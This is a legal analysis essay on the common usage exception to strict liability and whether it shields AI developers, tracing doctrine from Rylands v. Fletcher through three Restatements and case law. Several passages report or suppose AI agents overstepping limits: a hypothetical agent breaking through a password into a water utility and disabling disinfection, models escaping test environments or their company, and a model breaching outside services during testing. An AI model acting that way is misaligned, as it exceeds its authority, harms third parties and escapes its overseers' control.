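# The common usage exception to strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and its application to AI

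## What is the common usage exception, and when is an activity common?

In American tort law, which determines when people must pay for harm they cause, the common usage exception exempts common activities from strict liability. Under strict liability, people who carry on an activity that stays dangerous however carefully it is done, such as blasting rock with explosives, must ordinarily pay for the harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Driving also injures many people, but because it is common, a careful driver who hits a pedestrian generally owes nothing. Legal scholars disagree about whether the exception would also protect companies that build and release artificial intelligence. Their disagreement depends in part on what courts count as common and how much weight courts give to whether an activity is common.

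The exception involves two rules of liability. Under negligence, the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* points out that the defendant may still have a defense, such as the victim's own carelessness.

In 2009 Maine's highest court adopted strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, overruling a 1950 precedent that required proof of negligence in blasting cases. The opinion, *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, appears in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*. Between October 2004 and August 2005, the company set off more than 100 blasts for a bridge project, the closest about 100 feet from Vera Dyer's house. Her sons then found that the basement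 floor had dropped by as much as three inches and had new cracks across it. Six of the blasts had slightly exceeded a federal guideline for ground vibration, and the family's expert testified that even blasting within the guideline could do damage if the house stood on loose fill. The trial judge, following the 1950 precedent, saw a real dispute over whether the company had been careless but ruled for it because there was too little evidence that the blasting had caused the damage.

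The Dyers no longer had to prove carelessness, but they still had to prove that the blasts had damaged the house, and the high court thought their evidence of this was good enough for a trial. If a blast within the guideline had cracked the floor, the Dyers would probably bear the loss under negligence, while the company could have to bear it under strict liability. The court didn't decide whether the company was liable. It sent the case back for a decision on whether this blasting was abnormally dangerous, which is when common usage is considered.

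### Where the exception came from

The exception goes back to the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill's reservoir broke through an abandoned mine shaft and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill's owners liable even though they had not themselves been careless. Gerald Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999) describes how judges narrowed the rule almost immediately. In the court below, Justice Blackburn would have held liable anyone who keeps on their land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes, but in the House of Lords, Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Later English judges took "natural" to mean ordinary, and Lord Moulton wrote in 1913 that liability required "some special use bringing with it increased danger to others".

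American states adopted *Rylands* unevenly, and in the 1930s the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and professors, set out to organize the law. The Institute publishes Restatements, which summarize the common law and bind a state's courts only so far as those courts adopt them. Its first Restatement of Torts came out in 1938, with the law professor Francis Bohlen as Reporter, or chief drafter. Section 520 imposed strict liability on "ultrahazardous" activities, the older name for abnormally dangerous ones. An activity qualified if it carried a risk of serious harm that the utmost care could not eliminate and "is not a matter of common usage". A comment added that a common activity was exempt from strict liability even if no amount of care could make it safe.

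No one seems to have stated such a rule before. The legal economist Steven Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, read 163 American cases decided through 1938, along with the main treatises and articles of the period, and found the rule in none of them. He found instead that courts had imposed strict liability for harm from fairly ordinary activities, in cases involving a leaking cesspool, a derailed train and ice that fell from a hotel's observation tower. The earliest trace he found of the rule is a draft of August 1934, which limited liability to activities carried on for a purpose "personal to the actor". He concludes that the drafters devised the requirement. He can only guess why, because the minutes of their meetings from 1934 to 1938 are missing, but he suggests that they wanted a convenient way to contain strict liability.

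Boston's account of the same drafts supports Bohlen a little more. Bohlen's notes cited the later English cases, and Boston thinks he meant "common usage" as a substitute for, or a better expression of, Lord Cairns's "non-natural" use. Bohlen also pointed out that New York and New Jersey had rejected *Rylands* in cases about steam boilers, which were by then in common use. Shavell answers that English judges excused ordinary uses of land because such uses are seldom very dangerous, and that they would not have excused a dangerous use merely because it was common. His clearest evidence is a 1994 House of Lords decision about a tannery's chemicals, which is weak evidence of what Bohlen could have read in 1934, and Lord Moulton's words can be read either way. Still, observing that ordinary activities are seldom dangerous is different from exempting common activities however dangerous they are.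 That exemption appears to have entered American law with Bohlen's Restatement.

### A factor to weigh or a complete bar

William Prosser, the Reporter for the Second Restatement, began in 1958 with a list of requirements that still included common usage. By 1963 he had given up on requirements. No definition, he told the Institute's council, could cover both atomic energy and a water tank in the wrong place. The version of section 520 that the Institute published in 1977 therefore has six factors for a court to consider:

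- (a) whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to people or property;
- (b) whether the harm is likely to be great;
- (c) whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk;
- (d) how far the activity falls outside common usage;
- (e) whether the location is unsuitable for it;
- (f) the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Prosser told the Institute's members that he found the approach unsatisfactory because it was so indefinite. In a comment on the section, he explained that a court will usually need to find several factors to impose strict liability but need not find all of them, "especially if others weigh heavily".

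The Third Restatement (2010) went back to requirements. Its section 20(b), which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces, requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it be "not one of common usage". Kenneth Simons, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (2009), welcomes the change for replacing a "spongy and indeterminate" test with a straightforward one. He notes that the drafters also expressly disavowed the activity's value to the community as a factor.

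When many people carry on a dangerous activity, the court's choice of Restatement can decide the case. Under the Second Restatement, the fact that an activity is common weighs against strict liability, but a court may still impose it if the danger is great enough or the location is unsuitable. Under the Third Restatement, a strict liability claim fails if the court finds the activity common, however great the danger. The first Restatement took the same position in 1938.

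| Restatement | Test for strict liability | Effect if the activity is common |
|---|---|---|
| First (1938) | Two requirements | Strict liability is ruled out |
| Second (1977) | Six factors, weighed together | One factor counts against strict liability |
| Third (2010) | Two requirements | Strict liability is ruled out |

Which of these applies depends on the state. Maine chose the Second Restatement in the Dyers' case, and its court listed Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island and West Virginia among the states that had done the same. Washington has also stayed with it. In *Schuck v. Beck* (2021), eleven years after the Third Restatement appeared, the Washington Court of Appeals applied the Second Restatement's 1977 sections to a tank of chlorine that a dealer had sold as scrap. The tank burst in a recycler's shear and killed a crane operator, and the court held the dealer strictly liable to an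 injured worker.

Other states have a separate rule for explosives. In 1973 thieves blew up a magazine holding about 80,000 pounds of explosives outside Anchorage and damaged buildings, some of them more than two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978), a majority of the Supreme Court of Alaska held the companies responsible for the magazine strictly liable. It did not rely on the six factors, because more than a century of decisions had settled the matter for explosives. One justice would have used the factors and reached the same result. According to the Maine court's survey, most states likewise hold a blaster liable once the victim proves causation, while New Hampshire still requires proof of negligence. A court hearing a blasting case in any of these states need not ask whether blasting is common.

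### Two ways of being common

Comment i to section 520 of the Second Restatement treats an activity as common if "the great mass of mankind" or many people in the community customarily engage in it. Driving a car meets this definition. Using explosives does not, and the Alaska court quoted the drafters' explanation. They accepted that explosives are "necessary to the construction of many public and private works", but "only a comparatively small number of persons" make, store, transport or use them. Blasting is therefore not common under this definition, even though nearly everyone benefits from tunnels and road cuttings, because only the people who do the blasting count.

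Bohlen had used almost the same words in 1938, and Boston and Shavell disagree about how many activities those words exempt. Boston takes "the great mass of mankind" literally, so that the clause exempts driving, perhaps railroads, and very little else. He thinks Bohlen intended this, because Bohlen wanted businesses to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell thinks the clause exempts most dangerous activities in the country. They disagree partly because Boston is describing the 1938 text, while Shavell is describing how courts and the Third Restatement's drafters later interpreted it.

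Those drafters described two ways an activity can be common in comment j to section 20. One is that it is carried on "by a large fraction of the people in the community", as driving is. They reasoned that the people who take part in such an activity impose its risk on one another. Shavell presumes that hunting and boating would also qualify. By his figures, 17.7 million Americans, or about one in eighteen, hunted with firearms in 2015, so the fraction may not have to be very large.

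An activity can also be common because it is "pervasive within the community", even if only one company does it. Examples are the transmission of electricity and natural gas. One utility may own all the wires in a town, but they run down every street. Shavell thinks water companies and airlines could qualify for the same reason.

This second route at first seems inconsistent with the passage on explosives, because few people transmit power or do blasting, and many benefit from both. The difference seems to be physical presence. Power lines are everywhere all the time, whereas blasting, as the drafters noted in 1938, is done in response to conditions that are "usually of brief duration". If this is the right way to reconcile the two comments, widespread benefit does not make an activity common under either of them. The Third Restatement does, however, extend the exception to a large operator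 whose equipment has spread through the community, which a court that merely counted operators under comment i would not have done.

An activity can also become common over time. In his 1938 comments, Bohlen treated flying as ultrahazardous because even the best airplane might crash on the people below. Today courts usually apply negligence when an aircraft damages property on the ground. Commonness does not fully explain this change, because airplanes have also become much safer. But the drafters of comment j clearly expected some activities to become common in this way. In a 2005 draft that Simons quotes, they thought that once an activity "has moved beyond its initial stages" and become normal, this tends to settle doubts about whether people should engage in it at all.

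### Crop spraying and fireworks

Whether an activity is abnormally dangerous is a question of law, so judges decide it rather than juries. Even so, their rulings on common usage are inconsistent.

In *Langan v. Valicopters* (1977), spray from an aircraft drifted onto an organic farm in Washington, and the farmers lost their organic certification. The state's supreme court held the sprayers strictly liable. It acknowledged that crop dusting was prevalent in the area but found that it was not in common usage because comparatively few people carried it on. In 1998, a Pennsylvania court found that storing Thimet, a highly toxic pesticide, was common. Boston reports that the court relied on evidence that Thimet was used on four million of the 36 million acres of American farmland treated with any pesticide, or one acre in nine. Storing a chemical differs from spraying it from the air, but the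 larger difference between the cases is that the Washington court counted operators while the Pennsylvania court counted acres. Shavell notes that the Third Restatement's reporters list spraying itself as an activity that some courts have found common and others uncommon.

The reporters list operating a dam and breaking pavement with a machine mounted on a backhoe among the activities that courts have called common, though the great mass of mankind has never done either. A Wisconsin court went further in 1991, holding that depositing certain hazardous compounds in a landfill was common usage and remained so after regulations made it unlawful.

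Boston attributes this looseness to how rarely common usage determined the outcome of a case. He reviewed roughly 100 decisions, most of them under the Second Restatement, and found that courts usually refused strict liability because they thought reasonable care could make the activity safe enough, which is factor (c). What they added about common usage was seldom needed for the result, so they had little reason to work out a consistent test. A court that adopts the Third Restatement would have these rulings as precedents on common usage, which can now defeat a claim by itself.

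Courts have disagreed most plainly about fireworks displays. In *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp* (1991), a mortar had tipped over during a public Fourth of July display in Puyallup, Washington, and its shell exploded near the crowd, burning a spectator. The company that staged the display argued that fireworks are a common way to celebrate the holiday. The Supreme Court of Washington rejected the argument because, although many people enjoy fireworks, "few persons set off special fireworks displays", and state law required a license to do so. Seven years later, an Illinois appellate court conceded that large numbers of individuals did not display fireworks, but held that the displays were a matter of common usage because many people watched them and many towns put them on.

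Boston says that common usage was not the controlling consideration in either case. This is plausible for Illinois, where the court also took a milder view of the danger, but doubtful for Washington. The court in *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corporation* found that the fairground was a suitable place for a display and that the value of the tradition outweighed its risks, so factors (e) and (f) both favored Pyrodyne. It also quoted, with apparent approval, an earlier judge's view that danger alone does not suffice and that at least one of factors (d), (e) and (f) must be present, which left only (d), common usage, to support strict liability under section 520. If the majority had counted the spectators, as the Illinois court did, Pyrodyne would probably have escaped strict liability under that section. The Kleins would then have had to rely on the court's second ground, a statute on insurance for fireworks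 displays that it read as imposing strict liability. A concurring justice would have relied on that statute alone.

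## Does mass use of AI bring it within the exception?

The gap between the number of providers and the size of the audience is far larger for AI than it was for fireworks. A handful of companies build the most capable models. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet said that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Many people presumably use both, so the figures can't simply be added, but each is more than a tenth of the world's population. That is larger than the share of Americans who hunt, an activity Shavell presumes is common.

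A court would care more about how many people use AI in its own community, and those numbers are also large. The Florida Attorney General alleged in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) that ChatGPT had millions of users in the state, including thousands in the county where he filed suit.

These figures suggest a simple argument against strict liability, but it is weak because it uses "AI" in two senses. The argument is that more than a billion people use AI, and an activity that is widespread or pervasive in a community is in common usage. AI is therefore not abnormally dangerous, at least under the Third Restatement, and people it injures must prove negligence or find some other ground for their claim. The premise that a billion people use AI is about using a chatbot, while the conclusion is about everything an AI company does.

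Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), came close to making this argument before ChatGPT existed. He applied the Second Restatement's six factors to robots, by which he meant software as well as machines, and expected devices with AI to be in common use "at some point in the future". He was right about chatbots, at least. But factor (d) concerns how common the defendant's own activity is, and if the defendant is the manufacturer, the widespread use he predicted doesn't settle that.

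Common usage was also only a small part of his case. He thought that AI products would probably do less harm than products operated by people, and that their value might far exceed their risks. He conceded that factor (c) favored strict liability, because reasonable care can't remove all the risks of a system whose behavior is unforeseeable by design, but he didn't think this factor was enough by itself.

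### The AI company as an electric utility

Developers, the companies that train models and decide how to release them, have a better version of the argument, which doesn't depend on treating their users as participants. It relies on the discussion of electric utilities in comment j to the Third Restatement. An AI company could argue that it is in the same position because it is one supplier whose service most of the community uses at home, at school and at work. Few others train large models, but this doesn't distinguish the company from a utility, since few others transmit power.

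The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) makes a similar comparison in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He calls AI a platform technology, like electricity, telephones, the internet and the railroads, because he expects most other activity to be built on it. He points out that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and says it would be "incoherent" to sue a power company because a customer misused electricity.

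Ball's argument, though, is about customers' misuse of a model, not about common usage. He opposes making developers pay when that misuse hurts someone else, whatever the liability rule, and the bills he mainly has in mind relied on negligence. His reasoning would apply even if only one household in a hundred had electricity, so it does little to show that a developer's activity is common. He also accepts liability for harm from a company's own operations. His examples are a badly maintained power line that starts a fire, a negligently managed data center that explodes, and a model that gets out of its test environment and defrauds people.

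Ball's power line example creates a difficulty for anyone combining his argument with comment j. He says that liability for power-line fires is often strict. In a state that follows the Third Restatement, that strict liability would have to come from a rule other than the one for abnormally dangerous activities, because the drafters considered power transmission common. Utilities can therefore face strict liability even when the exception applies to them.

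Ball also notes that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. His own proposal would protect developers from misuse claims only if they met the standards of private bodies licensed by the government. A court that treated an AI company as a utility under comment j would exempt it from strict liability without imposing any obligations in return.

### Critics who rely on other grounds

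Common usage matters less to other opponents of strict liability. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cecil Abungu and his co-authors argue that advanced AI shouldn't be classed with blasting and keeping wild animals. The dangers of those activities have already materialized, and both experts and the public recognize them. They say neither is true of the global catastrophes that some people fear from AI. They add that AI could benefit society well beyond its developers' profits.

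None of this depends on how many people use AI. The point about whether AI's dangers have materialized is also weaker than it looks, because the Third Restatement requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk, not a history of disasters, and a court will normally hear a claim for damages only after someone has been hurt. Disagreement among experts is a more serious difficulty for a plaintiff, who would have to persuade a judge that the risk was highly significant.

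In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan invokes common usage because a growing number of developers will be able to build dangerous models, not because AI has a billion users. He puts more weight on two other objections. Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to those who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them, and he fears that strict liability would discourage developers from releasing useful capabilities.

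### Users, businesses and developers

The mass-use argument is strongest when the defendant is an ordinary user. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a medicine and passes the answer on to a neighbor, who is then harmed. A large fraction of the community asks chatbots for information, so the activity is common under either Restatement. But the exception hardly matters here, because a court would be unlikely to find the activity dangerous enough for strict liability. It is much less common for a user to deliberately use a model to harm someone, but the victim can then sue for the intentional wrong and does not need strict liability.

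For a business that runs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, the answer depends on how the court describes the task. Answering customers' complaints with an agent may soon be as ordinary as answering them by telephone. Rachum-Twaig gives the example of AI medical equipment that is a patient's only treatment and that no human supervises. He thinks factor (e), the inappropriateness of the setting, might support strict liability there. The popularity of chatbots wouldn't make that practice common. A judge who counted operators, as the Washington court did with crop dusters, would count the hospitals that treat patients this way, while one who preferred the Pennsylvania court's count of acres might ask how much medical care AI provides.

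The number of users helps the developer least. Ramakrishnan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the few companies that dominate the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. So few companies are not a large fraction of any community, so a developer would have to persuade the court either to count its users, as the Illinois court counted the audience for fireworks, or to accept the comparison with a utility.

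The utility comparison is strongest when a chatbot's ordinary operation hurts someone, because chatbots are pervasive. It is much weaker when the harm comes from a model that a company uses internally, because the public has no contact with it. Ramakrishnan reports that at least one such model has already escaped from a frontier company and caused mischief outside it. Some supporters of strict liability are concerned with an earlier stage, the creation of the model. Gabriel Weil regards the training of frontier models as an uncommon activity, and an essay in Noema urges courts to apply the doctrine to "creating powerful new intelligent systems that we do not understand". Figures on chatbot use are not a direct answer to either argument.

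### Familiar chatbots, unfamiliar capabilities

Even if running a chatbot is common, people who are used to chatbots may not be used to what the newest models can do. The Florida Attorney General's complaint traces ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and notes that later models can search the web and operate a computer directly. The system behind the ChatGPT name has changed a great deal. By contrast, a community that has lived with power lines for decades has a fair idea of what they can do.

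Most users also don't have full access to the most dangerous capabilities. As Ramakrishnan recounts, Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organizations, including some that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer questions on some sensitive topics. OpenAI has a program in which users can verify their identity to do high-risk cybersecurity work. These arrangements resemble the license that helped persuade the Washington court that fireworks displays were uncommon. On that reasoning, a restricted hacking capability wouldn't be in common usage even if a billion people asked AI for recipes and help with homework.

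A developer could reply that driving has stayed common even as cars have become faster and more powerful. That is a fair answer when a new model only does familiar things better, but it is less convincing when the model makes a new kind of harm possible. Ramakrishnan contrasts sending e-mail very efficiently, which he says is not plausibly abnormally dangerous, with designing new pathogens autonomously. But he doubts that courts could draw a clear line between these extremes, and asks how they should classify a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or one that finds them only in simple code.

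Drivers endanger one another, but people who use a chatbot don't expose its developer to any risk comparable to the one a frontier model might create for them. This is a good reply to the argument from the number of users, but it doesn't defeat the comparison to utilities, because households don't endanger the power company either, and the drafters still treated the transmission of electricity as common.

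### How the Restatement changes the result

Suppose a developer releases a model with reasonable care, someone uses it to make a pathogen, and hundreds of people die. If the court accepts the utility comparison, a claim based on abnormal danger fails under the Third Restatement, no matter how great the danger.

Under the Second Restatement, mass use would help the developer under factor (d), and also under factor (f) as evidence of the activity's value to the community. Rachum-Twaig quotes the drafters' comment that value matters particularly when a community's prosperity "largely depends upon" the dangerous enterprise. The Florida Attorney General alleges that AI accounts for more than a third of US market value, and a developer could cite that allegation in its defense. The court would still have to weigh these factors against the degree of risk, the gravity of the harm and the inability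 of reasonable care to prevent it, and could impose strict liability even though AI was common.

If the court rejects the utility comparison, the developer may fare worse under the Third Restatement than under the Second. The families would still have to show that a highly significant risk remained despite everyone's reasonable care, but the developer could not rely on AI's value to the community, which might be enough to win under the Second Restatement even though its activity was uncommon.

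### What plaintiffs have pleaded

No known complaint or ruling treats an AI company's work as an abnormally dangerous activity, so no court is known to have decided whether AI is in common usage. The best-known suits concern conversations with chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025, and Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases. *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, concerns a user's suicide. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), plaintiffs in such cases rely on familiar doctrines such as negligence, wrongful death and strict products liability.

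Strict products liability, a separate doctrine that makes sellers pay for harm caused by defective products, has no common usage exception. A carmaker can be strictly liable for a defective brake even though driving is the standard example of a common activity. For chatbots, the dispute is over whether they are products. California courts are hearing a group of suits together as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", and the National Law Review reports that OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service". Ramakrishnan says that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

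Newer complaints follow the same pattern. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combine negligence with strict products liability. The plaintiff in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) adds negligent entrustment, a claim that the defendant carelessly gave something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it.

Florida's suit, which Rinkerman (2026) describes as the first by a state against OpenAI, uses the language closest to that of abnormal danger. The Florida Attorney General calls ChatGPT "an inherently dangerous product" and alleges that OpenAI recognizes a potential for human extinction. Yet his claims are for deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, misrepresentation and public nuisance. He doesn't explain why he left out a claim for abnormally dangerous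 activities, but it would fit poorly with the rest of his case. He argues that OpenAI could have reduced or avoided the harm with a safer design and better testing, whereas an abnormal danger claim would require him to show that a serious risk remained even with reasonable care.

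## Is developing a frontier model a different activity from using one?

Supporters of strict liability for developers treat making and releasing frontier models as a separate activity from using chatbots, which has become common. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wrote in a draft article that training and deploying these models are "clearly not activities of common usage, at least with current technology", because they need enormous computing resources. He concluded that the real dispute under the Third Restatement would be about how dangerous these activities are.

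Weil first circulated the article as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It is now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and Ramakrishnan lists it as forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil still described frontier AI as both uncommon and dangerous. But he slightly softened his claim in the draft that it would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation" for courts to treat any software project as abnormally dangerous. He said the innovation wouldn't be significant if judges understood the risks as he does, though he didn't think this was the most likely outcome.

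Few companies develop frontier models, partly because of the cost, and this supports the view that developing them is not in common usage. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that the largest US technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI that year. That figure combines several companies' spending and includes running models as well as training them, but almost no one else can spend on that scale.

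The legal test is how common an activity is, not how expensive. Blasting is uncommon because few people do it, even though dynamite is fairly cheap. High costs help Weil's argument only because they keep the number of developers small, which is why he adds "at least with current technology". If training gets cheaper, many more companies will be able to build a model as capable as today's best. But few models can be at the highest level of their time, so training a *frontier* model might stay uncommon. The model bill described in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) instead sets a fixed threshold of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Cheaper computing would bring more developers over that threshold, but a legislature, unlike a court following the Third Restatement, can impose strict liability on an activity however common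 it is.

### Four descriptions of one accident

Suppose a business tells an AI agent to collect data on local water prices. A password blocks the agent at the town's water utility, so it breaks into the network and accidentally shuts down the equipment that disinfects the water. Several hundred residents fall ill. They sue the developer, which trained the model and runs it for customers, for carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity. The court has to define that activity before it can decide whether it is common.

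| Description | Who does it | Is it common? |
|---|---|---|
| Using software | Nearly everyone | Yes |
| Supplying an AI service | A few companies that serve most of the community | Disputed; it depends on the comparison with utilities |
| Training a frontier model | A handful of companies | No |
| Releasing a model that can break into a utility's network | A few companies at first | No, but this could change |

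Under the Third Restatement, the residents' claim fails if the court adopts the first description. If it adopts the third, they can go on to argue that the activity is dangerous enough for strict liability. Neither Restatement's wording settles how broadly a court should describe an activity, so each side will propose the description that helps its case.

"Using software" is too broad a description because it leaves out everything that made the agent dangerous, just as "doing construction work" would be too broad for blasting. But a plaintiff can also make any activity look rare by adding enough detail. Few people drive a delivery van past a particular school at dusk, but driving is still common. A sensible description would include only the features that create the danger, which favors the last row of the table. However, the dangerous version of an activity is usually rarer than the harmless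 version, so if courts always describe activities by their danger, the common usage exception will seldom protect anyone.

### Gasoline trucks and gas mains

The supreme court of Washington faced a similar choice over gasoline. In November 1967, a trailer tank holding 4,800 gallons came loose from a truck in Olympia and crashed through a highway fence onto the road below. Carol House, who was seventeen, drove into the spilled gasoline and died in the fire. A jury accepted the defendants' evidence that they had taken care with the trailer. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), the court reversed, held the defendants strictly liable and sent the case back for a trial on damages alone.

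*Siegler* is good authority for describing an activity narrowly but weak authority on what counts as common. Every car on the road carried gasoline, but Justice Hale, who wrote the opinion, distinguished gasoline that a truck carries as cargo from the fuel in its own tank, because the quantity, bulk and weight of the cargo greatly increase the danger. He therefore described the activity by what made it dangerous. He conceded that hauling gasoline was in many respects "no more unusual" than collecting water, then concluded that it met all the Restatement's factors without discussing common usage separately. Today an oil company could argue under the Third Restatement that tank trucks are pervasive, since they supply filling stations in every town.

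The gas case, *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.* (1984), began on December 31, 1978, when Mark Brown lit an oil stove in his rented house. Natural gas had leaked from a damaged line several blocks away and, unable to rise through the frozen ground, had traveled sideways to the house's drain field. The explosion seriously injured Brown and destroyed the house. The trial judge held the gas company strictly liable, but the Court of Appeals disagreed. Six of the nine justices of the Washington Supreme Court also rejected strict liability, and the court sent the case back for a trial on negligence.

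Both appellate courts relied on the number of customers and the length of the pipes to find that piping gas underground was common. Judge Munson's opinion for the Court of Appeals (1983) cited the gas industry's estimate that 160 million people, or 70 percent of Americans, used piped gas at home. The Washington Supreme Court repeated the number and added that the country had 720,900 miles of distribution pipeline, 10,062 of them in Washington. Neither court counted gas companies, although the same supreme court had counted crop dusters seven years earlier and would count the people who set off fireworks displays seven years later.

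*New Meadows* is therefore a useful precedent for an AI company that compares itself to a utility, especially because the court applied the Second Restatement, decades before the Third extended the exception to pervasive activities. It also shows that the exception can defeat a claim by someone who doesn't take part in the common activity, since Brown's house had oil heating and he was probably not a gas customer.

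But the court relied on more than common usage. It also thought that reasonable care and strict regulation could eliminate the high degree of risk. Gas companies had to control corrosion, test their pipes and investigate leaks, and they added an odorant so that people would notice escaping gas. The court distinguished *Siegler* because a small buried pipe is not exposed to "careless drivers, faulty brakes, or slippery roads". Justice Rosellini, dissenting in *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, answered that pipes are exposed to careless excavators and faulty digging equipment. This was a good answer on the facts, because a contractor laying telephone cable had allegedly damaged the line.

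An ordinary chatbot with strong safeguards is more like the small pipe, and a frontier model at full strength is more like the tanker. The comparison is imperfect because a tanker carries its cargo and fuel in separate tanks, whereas the same model may help with homework and break into a network. Even so, the residents in the water case could identify the capability that hurt them.

Hale also supported strict liability because a gasoline fire tends to destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Munson saw no need for strict liability on this ground in *New Meadows*, where the cause of the fire was known. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims of AI can't prove negligence because the evidence about design, training and safety is "locked inside" developers' labs. This is a real burden, but a court can order a company to hand over its records, which isn't possible when the evidence has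 burned, as it did in Olympia.

### From training to use

Development is uncommon under either of the Third Restatement's tests, because few companies train frontier models and the public has little contact with the training. It can still cause harm outside the company. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School describes how an OpenAI model breached at least four outside services during testing. One was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI didn't realize it was responsible for that breach until nearly a week later.

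Internal deployment, a company's use of its own models inside the firm, is also uncommon if nobody else has the model. Ramakrishnan says that the main purpose is to automate AI research, and that companies also use these models to test and monitor other models. A developer might describe this as using AI to write software, which many businesses do. That description would be fair unless the internal model were much more capable than the ones those businesses use.

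Releasing a model through the company's own service is the hardest stage to classify. The activity is uncommon if a court counts operators, as in the crop dusting and fireworks cases, but common if it counts customers, as in *New Meadows*.

When a model's weights are released openly, the common usage exception may apply differently to the developer and to everyone else. Only a company that has a frontier model can publish its weights, so publishing them is rare. Once the weights are public, thousands of people may run and modify the model, and running it may become common. The Future of Life Institute's bill focuses on the publisher, who would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from models that others derive from the original.

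Ordinary use is the most common stage, and the bill exempts users and the businesses that deploy someone else's model. Porcaro suggests courts might hold the user and the company hosting the model jointly liable. That would extend strict liability to the people with the best claim to the common usage exception.

### If many developers can build dangerous models

Ramakrishnan predicts that more developers will be able to build dangerous models. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that the company's newest model, which had powerful hacking abilities, was "not a special model". Clark expected other companies to match it soon and open-source models from China to do so within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan argues that as such capabilities spread, it will be harder to argue that developing them is an abnormally dangerous activity.

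This argument is weak if the court counts developers. Even a hundred developers would be a tiny fraction of any community, and far more companies than that do blasting. The argument is stronger under the pervasiveness test. If copies of a capable open-weight model run in most offices, a court could find them as pervasive as gas mains. Even then, the pervasive activity would be running the models, which only a few companies would train and publish.

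A court would also have to decide whether to assess common usage at the date of release or the date of injury. Suppose a developer publishes a dangerous model when hardly anyone has one, and the model is in wide use by the time it injures someone. If the court uses the date of injury, the developer has helped to create its own exemption. Using the date of release would avoid this. It would also be fairer to the developer, which has to decide whether to release the model based on the facts at that time.

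The spread of capabilities matters more to assessing danger. When many models can already attack a network, releasing one more adds less risk. Ramakrishnan notes that it may help defenders more than attackers. Victims might also struggle to prove that this release made a difference.

### Makers and sellers of dangerous things

Ramakrishnan's other doctrinal objection is that courts rarely impose this liability on those who sell dangerous things. That objection would apply even if there were only one frontier developer in the world. His main example is *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.*, a 1985 Oregon Supreme Court case. In 1982 an inmate escaping from a jail shot Irving Burkett in the head with a tiny .22 handgun that, according to the complaint, was designed to be worn on a belt buckle. Burkett sued the manufacturers and alleged, among other things, that designing and marketing such guns was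 not a matter of common usage.

The court rejected the claim without needing to decide that point. Justice Jones wrote that strict liability rests on danger in the activity itself, and that making and marketing a non-defective gun is dangerous only because of what someone later does with it. He allowed that using the gun might be different. A developer could accept all of Weil's argument about common usage and still defeat a strict liability claim on this ground.

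The rule fits an open-weight release fairly well. The developer hands over the model, as a manufacturer hands over a gun, and can't control what happens next. It is hard to see a developer that offers the model through its own service as only a seller. It runs the model each time a customer sends a request, and it can monitor the customer, refuse the request or close the account. The developer's system would carry out the attack on the water utility, whereas Freedom Arms had no part in the shooting.

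The cause of the harm also matters. In the water case, the customer wanted a list of prices, and the agent broke into the network on its own. No one misused it, so *Burkett* has little bearing on the accident. If the customer had ordered the attack, the developer could argue that a criminal caused the harm, as in *Burkett*. The developer could also cite *New Meadows*, where the majority said that strict liability should not apply when an outside force beyond the defendant's control intervenes. Section 522 of the Second Restatement adopts the opposite rule, and under one of its comments even another person's unexpected act is immaterial once the defendant has created the abnormal risk.

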